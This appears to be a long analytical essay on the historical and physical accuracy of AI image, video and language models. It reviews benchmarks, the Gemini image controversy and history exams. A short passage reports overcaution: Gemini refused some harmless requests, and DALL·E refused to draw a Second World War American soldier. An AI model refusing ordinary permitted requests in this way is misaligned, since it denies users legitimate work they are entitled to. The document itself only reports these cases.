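De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the detector against human judgment. For each of 1,800 SD3 images, they asked three online participants whether it contained an anachronism. After removing unreliable participants, they kept 2,040 of the 5,400 answers. The detector matched the participants' majority view on 75% of images, compared with 72% for GPT-4o alone, 68% for Llama and 63% for Qwen.

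This comparison uses few human answers per image. With 2,040 answers for 1,800 images, at most 1,020 images can have two or more. The rest have one answer or none, so their "majority" answer reflects at most one person.

A bigger problem is that 75% agreement means little without the number of false alarms. If people saw anachronisms in a quarter of the images, a detector that never flagged anything would also agree with them 75% of the time. The paper and its appendices don't report how many images people flagged, or how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses.

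We can still work out what range the numbers allow. Let *q* be the share of images that the detector flags, *d* the share on which it disagrees with people, and *x* the share that it flags and people do not. People then flag *q* – *x* of the images along with the detector, and another *d* – *x* that it misses, so the share that people would flag is

*q* + *d* – 2*x*.

For SD3's 19th century, *q* is 20% and *d* is 25%, if the overall disagreement rate applies to that century. The false alarms, *x*, can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, so the rate by human judgment could be as low as 5% or as high as 45%. For the 1930s, with 25% flagged, it could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The true rates are probably near the middle of these ranges, but the published rates can't be read as the true ones. The participants were not historians, so their judgments may also contain errors.

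*AnachroBench*, a later benchmark by Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), gives a better idea of which flags to believe. They inserted modern objects such as helicopters and golf carts into 1,600 real photographs from 1870 to 1929. They then asked 18 image-reading models, including the three in the HistVis detector, whether the object was in the photograph and whether the scene was consistent with a given country and period.

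The models were much better at reporting the object than at judging whether the scene was consistent with its period. Llama gave the right answer about the object for both the original and the edited photograph in about nine pairs out of ten. But when the models had correctly reported the object in an edited photograph, Llama judged the scene inconsistent with its period only 23% of the time, Qwen 35% and GPT-4o 74%.

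Most HistVis questions are about specific objects, such as headphones or smartphones, which suits these models. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that the three models' answers differed most on questions about clothing "not typical for the 19th century", which require a judgment about the period. The findings about headphones are therefore more trustworthy than the count of modern clothes.

The direction of the error is harder to predict. Some models may tend to answer "yes" to vague questions. This would hide anachronisms in AnachroBench, where "yes" means that the scene is consistent, but produce false alarms in HistVis, where "yes" means that an anachronism is present. Park and colleagues did not test for this tendency.

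### Tests with human judges

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) avoids the problem by having people judge every image. Its 7,940 prompts are about things that change with time, including buildings before and after their demolition, such as the Berlin Wall on a given day in 1983, and maps, such as Europe in 1938. The prompts include no people, which keeps questions of stereotype out of the test. Two trained annotators used reference pictures to examine 500 images from five open models.

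No model got the time right in more than 75% of images in any category, and for historical maps the figure was as low as 15%. Better-looking images were not more accurate. FLUX.1-dev, which is related to the FLUX.1 model in HistVis, made 87% of its images without visible faults but got the time right in only 38%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older and cruder model, got it right in 46%, though with about 100 images per model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The automatic judges did poorly here too. The best, GPT-5, scored 72% on a measure for which random guessing gave 48%.

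Buildings are an especially clear test because architectural styles have fixed rules that experts know. In January 2025, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues asked five commercial image generators for 30 architectural styles and features (*Architecture inside the mirage*, 2026). Two architectural historians scored the 600 images. Accuracy ranged from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Google's Imagen 3. The generators did 2.7 times as well on common styles as on rare ones.

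The types of mistake are more informative than the scores. The generators often confused medieval styles with their 19th-century revivals. A Gothic Revival church is a later depiction of the Middle Ages, built by people who admired the period, and in many English-speaking countries photographs of these churches far outnumber photographs of unaltered medieval ones. The models therefore learn medieval architecture partly from Victorian versions of it, as they learn about the gold rush from westerns.

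The generators also added too much ornament. They got the Corinthian capital, the leafy top of a classical column, right 95% of the time. They got the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals right 5% of the time, often adding Corinthian leaves. If the captions were accurate, a model that matched its training data would make plain capitals as readily as leafy ones. Magrill and colleagues wonder whether the captions distinguished the three types well enough. Guidance could also contribute, since it exaggerates whatever distinguishes a caption, and models may associate "capital" mainly with carved leaves.

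All these generators are now old. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, Google's Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2, but it tests how well they edit pictures. Nobody appears to have published a test like HistVis on the image models of late 2026.

The closest available measure of historical accuracy in newer models is a set of scores in *ToolArtist* (2026) on WISE, a benchmark of general knowledge in images. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.80 out of 1 on questions of time, its lowest result in six categories and below the earlier Nano Banana's 0.87. A language model awards these scores, and 60% of the mark is for realism and beauty, so they are not rates of historical accuracy. Holtermann and colleagues also point out that only 167 of the WISE prompts concern time, and that most of those cover narrow matters such as the musical instruments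 of a period. Image models have improved a great deal since SD3, so the error rates in HistVis are best read as describing models from 2023 and 2024.

### Who appears in the picture

HistVis prompts describe the subject only as "a person", so the model also determines that person's apparent gender and race. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić ran FairFace, a program that classifies faces by these two traits, on all the images. It classified the people in SDXL's 17th-century images as 930 men and 70 women, and those in SD3's 1950s images as 300 men and 700 women.

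Checking such figures requires knowing who cooked, studied or farmed in each period. Records of this do not exist for most activities and centuries, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentages. If a group's share is *P* in the images and *E* in GPT-4o's estimate, the group is over-represented by *P* − *E* when that is positive and under-represented by *E* − *P* when it is negative.

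By this measure, FLUX.1 over-represented white people in all 20 categories, by between 19 and 68 percentage points. These gaps are too large to come from slightly wrong estimates, but they measure the difference from a world average, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić instructed GPT-4o to consider the whole world rather than one region. Most people in the 17th century lived in Asia, so a world average includes few white people. An image of white people in a Dutch kitchen of 1650 is accurate for the Netherlands. The fault is that the models so often depict Europe or North America when the prompt names no place.

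The results for gender are less clear. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić write that FLUX.1 tends to over-represent men, and in cooking it does, by 19 points on average. But in their table of averages, women are over-represented more than men in 16 of the 20 categories, with a gap of 44 points in art.

GPT-4o's estimates are also a weak standard, because GPT-4o learned about the past from surviving texts that have their own biases. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the estimates with statistics from Our World in Data and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The comparison covered gender and continent in three categories from the 19th century onwards, but not race or the two earliest centuries. The error for Europe's share in the 19th century was 17 points. Llama gave similar estimates, but two language models trained on much the same writing could easily share a mistake. De Rosa Palmini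 and Cetinić present the baseline as a rough guide to extreme cases. It can support the finding about white faces, but few conclusions about small differences.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known historical errors by an image generator came from Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained image generation in February 2024. Nover's *AI doesn't understand race* recounts that users soon posted images of Native Americans in Viking dress and of Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people as Nazi soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the feature launched.

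Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world would ask for images of, for example, football players or someone walking a dog. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. In the post, he did not explain how the tuning worked, such as whether it changed the image model itself or rewrote users' prompts before the model received them.

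These images resulted from Google's correction, which overrode whatever the model had learned from its training data. Photographs of German soldiers from the Second World War show almost exclusively white men, as do films about them, so a model that followed either would have drawn white men. The images therefore reveal little about the model's knowledge of history, but they are good evidence that a product can be wrong about the past for reasons unrelated to its data.

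Nover suggests that the tuning was meant to compensate for skewed training data, and HistVis shows why a company might want to do that. Showing a range of people is better than showing only Europeans for "a person cooking in the 17th century", but it is worse for a German soldier in 1943. Treating these requests differently requires knowing who was where at the time, and mistakes about that were much of the image model's original problem.

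Company rules can also leave gaps in generated images of the past. When Nover's outlet, GZERO, asked OpenAI's DALL·E for an American soldier in the Second World War, it refused. It drew American soldiers from every conflict up to and including the First World War, but none from later conflicts. Another generator, Midjourney, drew German soldiers from various wars without any swastikas.

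## Generated video: period detail and physical laws

A writer can say that Odysseus wore a cloak without giving its colour. A video generator has to show a specific colour, weave and drape, and keep all three consistent across frames. It also has to show how Odysseus walks, what the street is made of and what the people in the crowd look like. Still images share part of this problem, but video adds movement, and there is no footage of people moving from before the late nineteenth century.

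A video shows so many details that errors are likely. Suppose a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A paragraph that specifies five details will be free of errors 77% of the time, but a shot that shows thirty will be free of them only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), at the same accuracy per detail. In practice mistakes cluster, because a model that depicts the wrong period will get many details wrong at once. Still, a single mistake in a video is weaker evidence of ignorance than a single mistake in a paragraph.

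### Historical videos of 2026 and their critics

A short episode of Terra X, a documentary series from the German public broadcaster ZDF, has an AI-generated scene of men plotting against British rule in a Boston tavern in December 1773. In *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, Warkus (2026) describes the scene's capes and three-cornered hats, candles and lamps, haze of pipe smoke, and drinkers at tables and along a counter. Warkus argues that AI footage in history documentaries reflects the imagery of popular culture more than the events.

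The hats and pipes suit 1773, but the long counter is doubtful. Colonial taverns usually served drinks from a small caged booth in the corner of a room. Long bars became common in the nineteenth century, and most people know them from the saloons in westerns.

A reader commented under the article that broadcasters used to film such scenes with underpaid amateur actors, and that AI only makes them cheaper. A re-enactment could have had the same counter, but somebody has to build or hire a counter for a film set, which gives them a chance to check whether taverns had them. In a generated scene, the counter appears without anyone asking for it, and an editor has to notice it afterwards.

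Elon Musk made the most ambitious claim of accuracy. He disliked Christopher Nolan's 2026 film of the *Odyssey* and promised that Grok Imagine, the video generator from his company xAI, would make a full-length version before the end of the year. Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* quotes him as promising that it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer".

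Digital Camera World noticed that in the AI footage Musk linked to, Odysseus appears to be wearing foam earplugs. These went on sale in the 1970s. They also contradict the poem, in which Odysseus blocks his crew's ears with beeswax but listens to the Sirens himself, tied to the mast. The likely cause, as with the headphones in generated images of the 17th century, is that most pictures of people with blocked ears show modern earplugs.

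In October, the Grok Imagine account posted the first episode of an *Odyssey* series. The post credited a production company, Wonder Studios, and a director, Dev Walker, and offered a full breakdown of how they made it. People therefore chose the shots and approved the results, so some of the errors may be theirs.

A group of archaeologists and art historians replied in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Múlt-kor's *A mesterséges intelligencia sosem fog pontos történelmi filmet készíteni* (2026) summarises their argument. Excavators at Bronze Age Troy find plenty of spindle whorls and loom weights, but the cloth has rotted away. A generator can't leave a gap where the cloth should be, so it fills it with details from films, paintings and video games. The invented cloak looks as certain as everything else in the picture. The group would prefer software that shows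 several possible reconstructions and separates documented parts from guesses. Two sets of guidelines for virtual heritage, the London Charter of 2009 and the Seville Principles of 2011, already require this. The group also thinks AI could analyse thousands of excavation reports at once, for instance to trace how a style of pottery spread.

The point about the cloak applies to every film, including those made without AI. Nolan's costume designers had to choose a costume for Agamemnon. Getty's *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey* quotes a scholar who liked the black armour but thought it looked "more like Batman than a Bronze Age warrior". Generators have an advantage here because they can easily make a hundred versions of a cloak. If the versions varied as widely as the evidence allows, together they would show the uncertainty that a single clip hides.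 But a model trained on films and paintings will probably vary the cloak only as much as films and paintings do.

It is also unclear which period an accurate *Odyssey* should match, because the poem took shape centuries after the Bronze Age palaces fell and mixes memories of them with the outlook of the Iron Age. Homer's heroes cremate their dead, for example, while the Mycenaean Greeks usually buried theirs, so a film can't always be faithful to both the poem and the archaeology. The Spectator's *Would Grok's Odyssey be better than Nolan's?* (2026) adds that although fire and war destroyed Troy around 1200 BC, there is no evidence that the attackers were Greeks.

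AI-generated history videos also have a large audience on social media. The account "Chloe vs History" recreates events from Pompeii to the trenches of the First World War. According to Internazionale's *Gli strani viaggi nel passato con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), such videos fascinate many viewers and infuriate historians. In *The Past Goes Viral* (2026), Larman is more favourable and thinks their success points to "an entirely new future for how we tell the past".

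Generated video of the trenches is easier to check than generated video of Pompeii, because cameramen filmed the trenches. But historians think the cameraman staged the most famous shot in *The Battle of the Somme* (1916), in which British soldiers climb out of a trench and some fall, so even real footage of the war has to be used carefully.

Models can learn what prehistory looked like only from reconstructions, which researchers found to be biased long before AI. The anthropology magazine Sapiens describes two studies. Stephanie Moser examined 550 published reconstructions of human evolution and found that they showed only males hunting, making tools and art, or performing rituals. Diane Gifford-Gonzalez looked at 231 pictures of prehistoric men and found none in which a man touched a child, a woman or an older person, so a model could reproduce these pictures perfectly and never show a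 father holding a baby.

### Benchmarks of culture

These cases don't give an error rate, because critics chose clips that annoyed them and companies chose clips they liked. No published benchmark appears to count period errors in video the way HistVis does for images. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close by testing whether videos accurately show the customs of different countries.

For *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) started with 981 descriptions of scenes in ten countries, such as a Muslim Indian family enjoying a halal feast at home. They divided each scene into identity (who the people are and what they wear), behaviour (gestures and manners) and context (the setting). One AI model wrote questions about details that should be visible, such as whether the left side of a kimono lies over the right, and another answered the questions based on the videos. The researchers also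 asked 45 residents of nine of the countries to rank the three video models by how faithfully they depicted the culture.

| Model | Identity | Behaviour | Context | Average | Residents' average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.94 |
| LTX-2 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 2.39 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 1.66 |

LTX-2 scored best on a standard measure of visual quality, but residents ranked it last. Rani and colleagues reasonably conclude that a good-looking video need not be faithful to a culture. Their own score doesn't match human judgment well either, since residents preferred Veo, which had the lowest average on that score. This comparison is rough because they tested Veo on only a tenth of the scenes to save money.

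They also removed the country's name from the prompts to see whether a model would associate a namaste greeting with India without being told. They report that LTX-2 scored 23 to 36 percentage points lower without the name, and they conclude that models rely heavily on it. But they compared short prompts without the name to long prompts that included the name and also described the clothes and setting. When the short prompts kept the name, LTX-2 scored only about 6 points higher than without it, and Veo about 5, so most of the reported drop came from losing the description. If dates work like country names, a user who wants an accurate video of a tavern in 1773 will gain more by describing the tavern than by naming the year, but the user has to know what the tavern looked like.

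Han, Su and colleagues (2026) relied more on people in *CultureVidBench*. They wrote 1,000 prompts about 12 countries, used them to test seven models, and had three raters from the relevant country judge each of 1,176 sampled videos. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings for showing the right cultural element ranged from 0.36 for LTX-2.3 to 0.77 for Veo 3.1 Fast. The models did worst on visible writing, where the highest score was 0.43. When the prompt asked for shogi, a Japanese board game, HunyuanVideo produced something like Western chess. All the models struggled with the Ethiopian way of making the sign of the cross, with the fingers pinched together.

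In both benchmarks, models handled objects and settings better than actions. Han and colleagues found that models did better on buildings, clothes and food than on greetings and rituals, and in CultureScore the setting was the easiest part for every model. We should expect a larger gap for the distant past. Museums have eighteenth-century coats, and paintings show people wearing them. But no footage shows how people then bowed, carried water or sat down in a hooped skirt, so a model can learn these movements only from actors.

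Neither benchmark was designed to test whether details fit the period. A rater from Japan can spot errors in a video of a Japanese wedding from experience, but no living rater has seen Boston in 1773. A test of period detail would need historians as raters, and would need to let them answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Scores on physical tests

Physics has an advantage over history as a test because the correct answer can often be computed or filmed. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments, such as toppling dominoes, for Physics-IQ, a benchmark they released in January 2025. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. *GEOPHYS* (2026) counts 38 experiments on solid objects, 15 on fluids, 8 on light, 3 on heat and 2 on magnetism. The model receives a description of the experiment and the frame at three seconds,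 or the first three seconds of footage if it accepts video, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

The benchmark compares the generated video with the real one by four measures: where movement happens, where and when it happens, where and how much, and how far the pixels differ. The second take shows how closely a perfect answer could match, since real dominoes never fall in exactly the same way twice. In the current version, the score for each video is

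score = ¼ × (*v*₁/*r*₁ + *v*₂/*r*₂ + *v*₃/*r*₃ + *r*₄/*v*₄),

with each ratio capped at 1. Here *v*₁ to *v*₃ are the overlaps in movement between the generated video and the first take, and *r*₁ to *r*₃ are the same overlaps between the two real takes. The last ratio uses pixel differences, for which lower is better, so it is upside down. A score of 100% would mean that the generated video matched the first take as well as the second take did.

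No model in the original study reached 30%, and the models with the most realistic videos were not the best at physics. But flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test cases and found unclear prompts in 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed. They think a good prompt, like an exam question, should give enough information to predict the outcome without revealing it. After they corrected the prompts, recordings and scoring, the ranking of six models changed considerably, with Wan 2.2 falling from first place to third.

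Among models that start from a single frame, the one introduced in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) had the highest score on the corrected benchmark in September 2026, at 45.5%. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports 52% for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 that is given the first three seconds and keeps the most promising of ten attempts. Part of its improvement came from extra slots inside the network that hold a forecast of how the scene will develop and add only 0.45% to the number of parameters. These scores don't show exactly how much models have improved since 2025, because the scoring has changed.

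In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used no reference recordings. They looked for relations that hold at any scale, so nobody needs to know how large the objects are. If someone throws a ball at 45° and it lands at the height it started from, its greatest height is a quarter of the distance it travels. Two pendulums of equal length should swing in step even if one weighs more. The team built 40 such tasks and had eight models generate four videos for each.

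Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 18.81. The physics part typically gives partial credit using the formula 1/(1 + |*e*|/*a*), where *e* is the error and *a* is the tolerance set for the task. An error as large as the tolerance therefore earns half marks, and the overall scores are not percentages of correct answers. The measurements seem sound, because computer animations that obeyed the laws scored 97.5 on average.

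Scores on single tasks vary far more than the overall scores. All eight models scored between 93 and 99 on connected vessels, where water should stand at the same level in each. On free fall they averaged 27, although every clip passed an automatic consistency check. No model earned any marks for physics on a block of ice with a stone inside, where the water level should drop as the ice melts and the stone sinks.

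The free-fall result suggests that models don't simply learn whatever they see most often, since things fall in a huge amount of footage. Any single frame can show that a water surface is level, but the law of falling can only be seen across frames, because the distance fallen must grow with the square of the time. A clip can break this law and still look like something falling. Footage also contains slow motion, cuts and changes of speed, which make the pattern harder to learn.

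### Imitation and physical laws

A model could pass such tests by imitating clips it has seen or by following a general rule. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two using a simulator that could produce any number of clips of simple shapes moving and colliding in two dimensions. Their models did very well on new clips similar to the training clips, and larger models and more data improved results on new combinations of elements from those clips. The models failed when the motion was outside the range of the training clips.

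In those cases the models imitated the closest training example. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. Kang and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not be enough for them to discover physical laws. A model that handled history the same way would generate scenes from the gold rush, which began in 1848, when prompted for California in 1847.

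A study from November 2026 found more than imitation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six existing video generators and trained them further on 5,206 computer-rendered clips of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for reproducing the video, and no part of it stated a law of motion. The clips themselves did obey the law, which for a lamp swinging after the shaking has stopped is

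θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = 0.

Here θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, θ′ and θ″ are its speed and acceleration, ω sets the natural rhythm of the swing and ζ is a small amount of damping. For small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the period stays the same however far the lamp swings. For wide swings the pull towards the centre is weaker than that, and the period grows roughly as

*T* ≈ *T*₀ (1 + θ₀²/16),

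where *T*₀ is the period of a small swing and θ₀ is the starting angle in radians. A lamp released at 60° takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10°.

This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training, because most of the swings were small. Yet when Li, Wang and colleagues gave the models two seconds of a swinging lamp to continue, five of the six lengthened the period for wide swings. To check that the models weren't copying the rhythm of those two seconds, the researchers replaced the clip with a false swing whose period did not depend on the angle. The models still lengthened the period almost as much.

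Most models failed when they had only one frame to start from. Given a lamp at 60°, two of them left it motionless in the air. Only Wan produced wide swings with about the right period, and only in three of four sets of runs. A single frame shows where the lamp is but not how fast it is moving, and the training clips had always begun with a lamp at rest. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law", because the model may have inferred the wrong starting conditions.

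In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the state of a scene from its dynamics, meaning how the state changes. They also point out the opposite problem, that a video of a falling apple doesn't show that the model understands gravity if the prompt says that the apple falls. Likewise, if the prompt mentions three-cornered hats, the hats in the video aren't evidence that the model knows what people wore in 1773.

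None of the models could produce a normal swing before the extra training, so the lamp study doesn't show that ordinary video had already taught them this law. But ordinary video did make a difference. Two models trained on the lamp clips without earlier training on general video fitted the clips more closely than Wan and even learned the longer period of wide swings. However, they couldn't keep the lamp's shape when they started from a single frame at a wide angle. They also merged three lamps into one in the centre of the picture, where every training clip had its lamp. The six pretrained models kept all three lamps.

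This may also explain part of what Kang and colleagues found, because they trained their models only on simulated shapes. Training on many kinds of scenes seems to help a model apply a rule to cases that the training clips for that rule do not cover.

### Which errors more data should reduce

When an actor in a western drops a revolver, it falls just as one did in 1849, but the street behind the actor may be wrong in every detail. Staged footage is therefore good evidence about gravity but poor evidence about the gold rush, and a video model learns from both the fall and the street.

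The earlier formula for what a model learns, which weights each type of medium by its share of the data, explains the difference. Nearly all live-action footage shows the same physical regularities, so the shares hardly matter and almost any new footage helps. Period details vary between media, so the model's answer depends on which medium is most common.

In the invented gold rush example, 79% of the training pictures showed a finished wooden street, but only 10% of the real towns had one. A model that estimates the rate from 100 such pictures will typically miss 79% by about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 pictures, this falls to 0.4 points. The 69-point gap between the pictures and the towns stays the same, so more data of the same kind makes the model more consistent but not more accurate.

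Better training should therefore reduce anachronisms more reliably than media stereotypes. Giving Odysseus foam earplugs or showing people on mobile phones in 1936 contradicts both the historical records and the way films depict those periods. Stereotypes match the films, so with more footage from the same sources, a model's 1849 should come to look like a well-made western that gets the town wrong even though its hats and rifles are accurate.

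Models are more likely to improve on recent decades, because additional footage of real streets can correct errors learned from feature films. But no amount of video can supply the colours of cloth in Bronze Age Troy if nobody recorded them, although archaeologists may still find traces of dye.

Physical errors won't all disappear either. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the model on a block that rocks on its base during an earthquake and loses speed each time it hits the floor. The generated block lost less than a third as much speed as it should have. They suggest the error may occur because each impact lasts only a moment. To reproduce events like this, or a stone sinking out of melting ice, models probably need training footage chosen for the purpose.

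Such footage is easy to make for physics, because a computer can calculate the correct motion and render thousands of clips. A museum could similarly train a model on rendered mining camps full of tents. But historians would first have to decide what the camps looked like, and the model would be only as accurate as their reconstruction.

Better captions have the same limit. In *StrucPhysVideo*, captions that focused on the physics of a scene raised the scores of two existing models, presumably because the footage already showed the physics and the captions drew attention to it. A caption such as "western, filmed in 1956" could help a model separate a film from the period it depicts, but it couldn't add information about a real street that the film didn't show.

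Some errors involve both physics and history. We can calculate that the candles in the Boston tavern would give little light, but film crews usually add lamps off camera so that the audience can see the actors. A model trained on their films may learn that candles light a whole room. Training on more of these films would reinforce the mistake, while home videos of candles would help correct it.

These predictions are untested. A fair way to test them would be to run the same period prompts through successive versions of one video model and have historians count anachronisms and stereotypes separately. If the argument is right, anachronisms like the earplugs should disappear well before stereotypes like the saloon counter.

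## What language models know about history

A generated video of a Boston tavern is only indirect evidence of what the model has learned about taverns. A historian can ask a language model about taverns directly and check the answer. Researchers test language models on history in several ways, each of which can miss something.

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark, so a test can have tens of thousands of them, but some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Essay questions also test explanation. An examiner or another AI model marks each essay against a list of expected points, called a rubric, so a true point that isn't on the list earns nothing. Historians can also ask open questions and check every statement in the answer against sources. This catches invented quotations, but it is slow and easily misses omissions. The historian Lorna Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*,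 describes asking four models to explain effective forest management. All four gave detailed answers but omitted Indigenous forest management, which environmental scholars have documented extensively.

How much history a language model appears to know depends heavily on the test. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when the questions had not leaked into the training data, when they covered the whole world instead of just the West, and when models had to write their own answers.

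### Questions from the Seshat databank

Since 2011, the Seshat project has recorded which features past societies had, from writing and shields to hereditary elites. In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned part of this databank into a test in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. The test has about 36,000 data points on some 600 societies, most of them between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Research assistants took the data from scholarly publications, and experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the data points.

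Each question names a feature, a society and a range of dates, and offers four answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. "Inferred" means that historians rely on indirect evidence because direct evidence is thin. Shields in Bronze Age Latium, the region around Rome, count as present because they turned up in men's graves. Battle axes in the Indian kingdom of Magadha between 450 and 605 count as inferred present because the evidence is a Chinese traveller's account of a later army.

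Almost half of the correct answers (47%) are "present", so a model could do fairly well by always choosing it. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ¼ × Σ (questions with answer *c* that the model gets right / all questions with answer *c*).

A model that always chose "present" would score 25%, the same as random guessing. The seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used general test that also has four options per question. In plain accuracy, the best score on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page is 53%, only six points better than choosing "present" every time.

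Distinguishing evidence from inference was not the models' main difficulty. When Hauser and colleagues used only the categories "present" and "absent", balanced accuracy was between 57.6% and 63.2%, against 50% for guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-4o scored about 26 with or without the distinction.

The prompt may have lowered the scores. As printed in the paper, its general instructions assign the letter B to "absent", while the question assigns B to "inferred present". A model that correctly chose "absent" but used the lettering in the instructions would be marked wrong, even in the two-option version. The four worked examples before each question use the question's lettering, which should have reduced the effect.

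Some of the official answers are also debatable. Seshat lists the deification of dead Persian kings as "absent" because there is "no evidence" for it. It lists the spear-thrower in Bronze Age Yemen as "inferred absent" because it does not appear in rock art of warriors. Both answers are based on a lack of evidence, and a competent historian could easily label the first "inferred absent" and the second "absent". Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but they tested no experts, and a specialist on Rome might also do badly on questions about Micronesia.

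These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers planned to test newer ones, according to PsyPost's *AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge*, but no newer scores seem to be available. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) noted that researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on historical tasks. One benchmark from April 2026 had already begun such testing.

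### Essays on the Chinese imperial examination

For more than 1,300 years, China chose many of its officials by examination. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, built ProHist-Bench around this system. Historians wrote 400 questions that ask models to explain terms, set out facts, reason about the evidence or write an essay as an examination candidate. They also wrote 10,891 rubric items, about 27 per question. Each item is worth a set number of points, and the score is

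score = max(0, (points earned – points deducted) / points available).

One question requires a definition of the "vermilion script", a copy of a candidate's exam paper. An answer gets three points for explaining that clerks wrote the copy in red ink, and three more for explaining that the system was meant to stop examiners from favouring particular candidates. An answer loses five points for an invented reference.

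The table gives scores out of 100 for 12 of the 18 models, without the candidates' essays. The second column comes from a separate comparison with about 20 history professors and doctoral students.

| | Main test | Comparison with historians |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.1 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (thinking) | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.3 | 27.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.8 | 28.5 |
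| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 14.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Historians without books | | 29.3 |
| Historians with books | | 60.7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise how low these scores are, but the rubrics contain more detail than most specialists can remember. The best models did slightly better than historians who worked from memory, which is the fairer comparison for a model without documents. Historians with reference works did twice as well, but giving the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia didn't consistently improve their scores. Wikipedia probably lacks the details that earn points, so this result doesn't show how models would do with a specialist library.

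DeepSeek-R1 marked all the answers, including its own. Gao and colleagues chose it because its marks agreed best with those of historians on a sample of 50, with a correlation of 0.77. Its marks are accurate enough to separate Qwen3-235B from Llama 4 Scout, but too imprecise to rank the top few models reliably.

The models often gave a correct general definition but left out specifics, such as the names of punishments for cheating. They also confused institutions of different dynasties. Some equated the metropolitan examination of the Ming and Qing with a differently named examination of the Tang and Song. They did worst at combining different scholars' views, where no model met more than 23% of the rubric items.

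Some models did much better when writing as a candidate, and Qwen3-Max scored 87 on this task. The "eight-legged essay" has a strict structure, which a model can follow with little knowledge of how the examinations worked. But a model loses 60 points for using a forbidden character from an emperor's name, because this mistake could disqualify a real candidate.

Historians also make the kind of dating error for which a model loses three points. A sample question in the paper places the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign in 1749 instead of 1781.

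### The Polish school-leaving examination

In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers of the *Matura*, the Polish school-leaving examination, from 2023 to 2025. They asked every question three times, and an experienced examiner checked the marks. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
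| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Grok 4 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 94.7 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 88.5 | 85.4 |
| Students | 45.1 | 42.4 | 44.7 |

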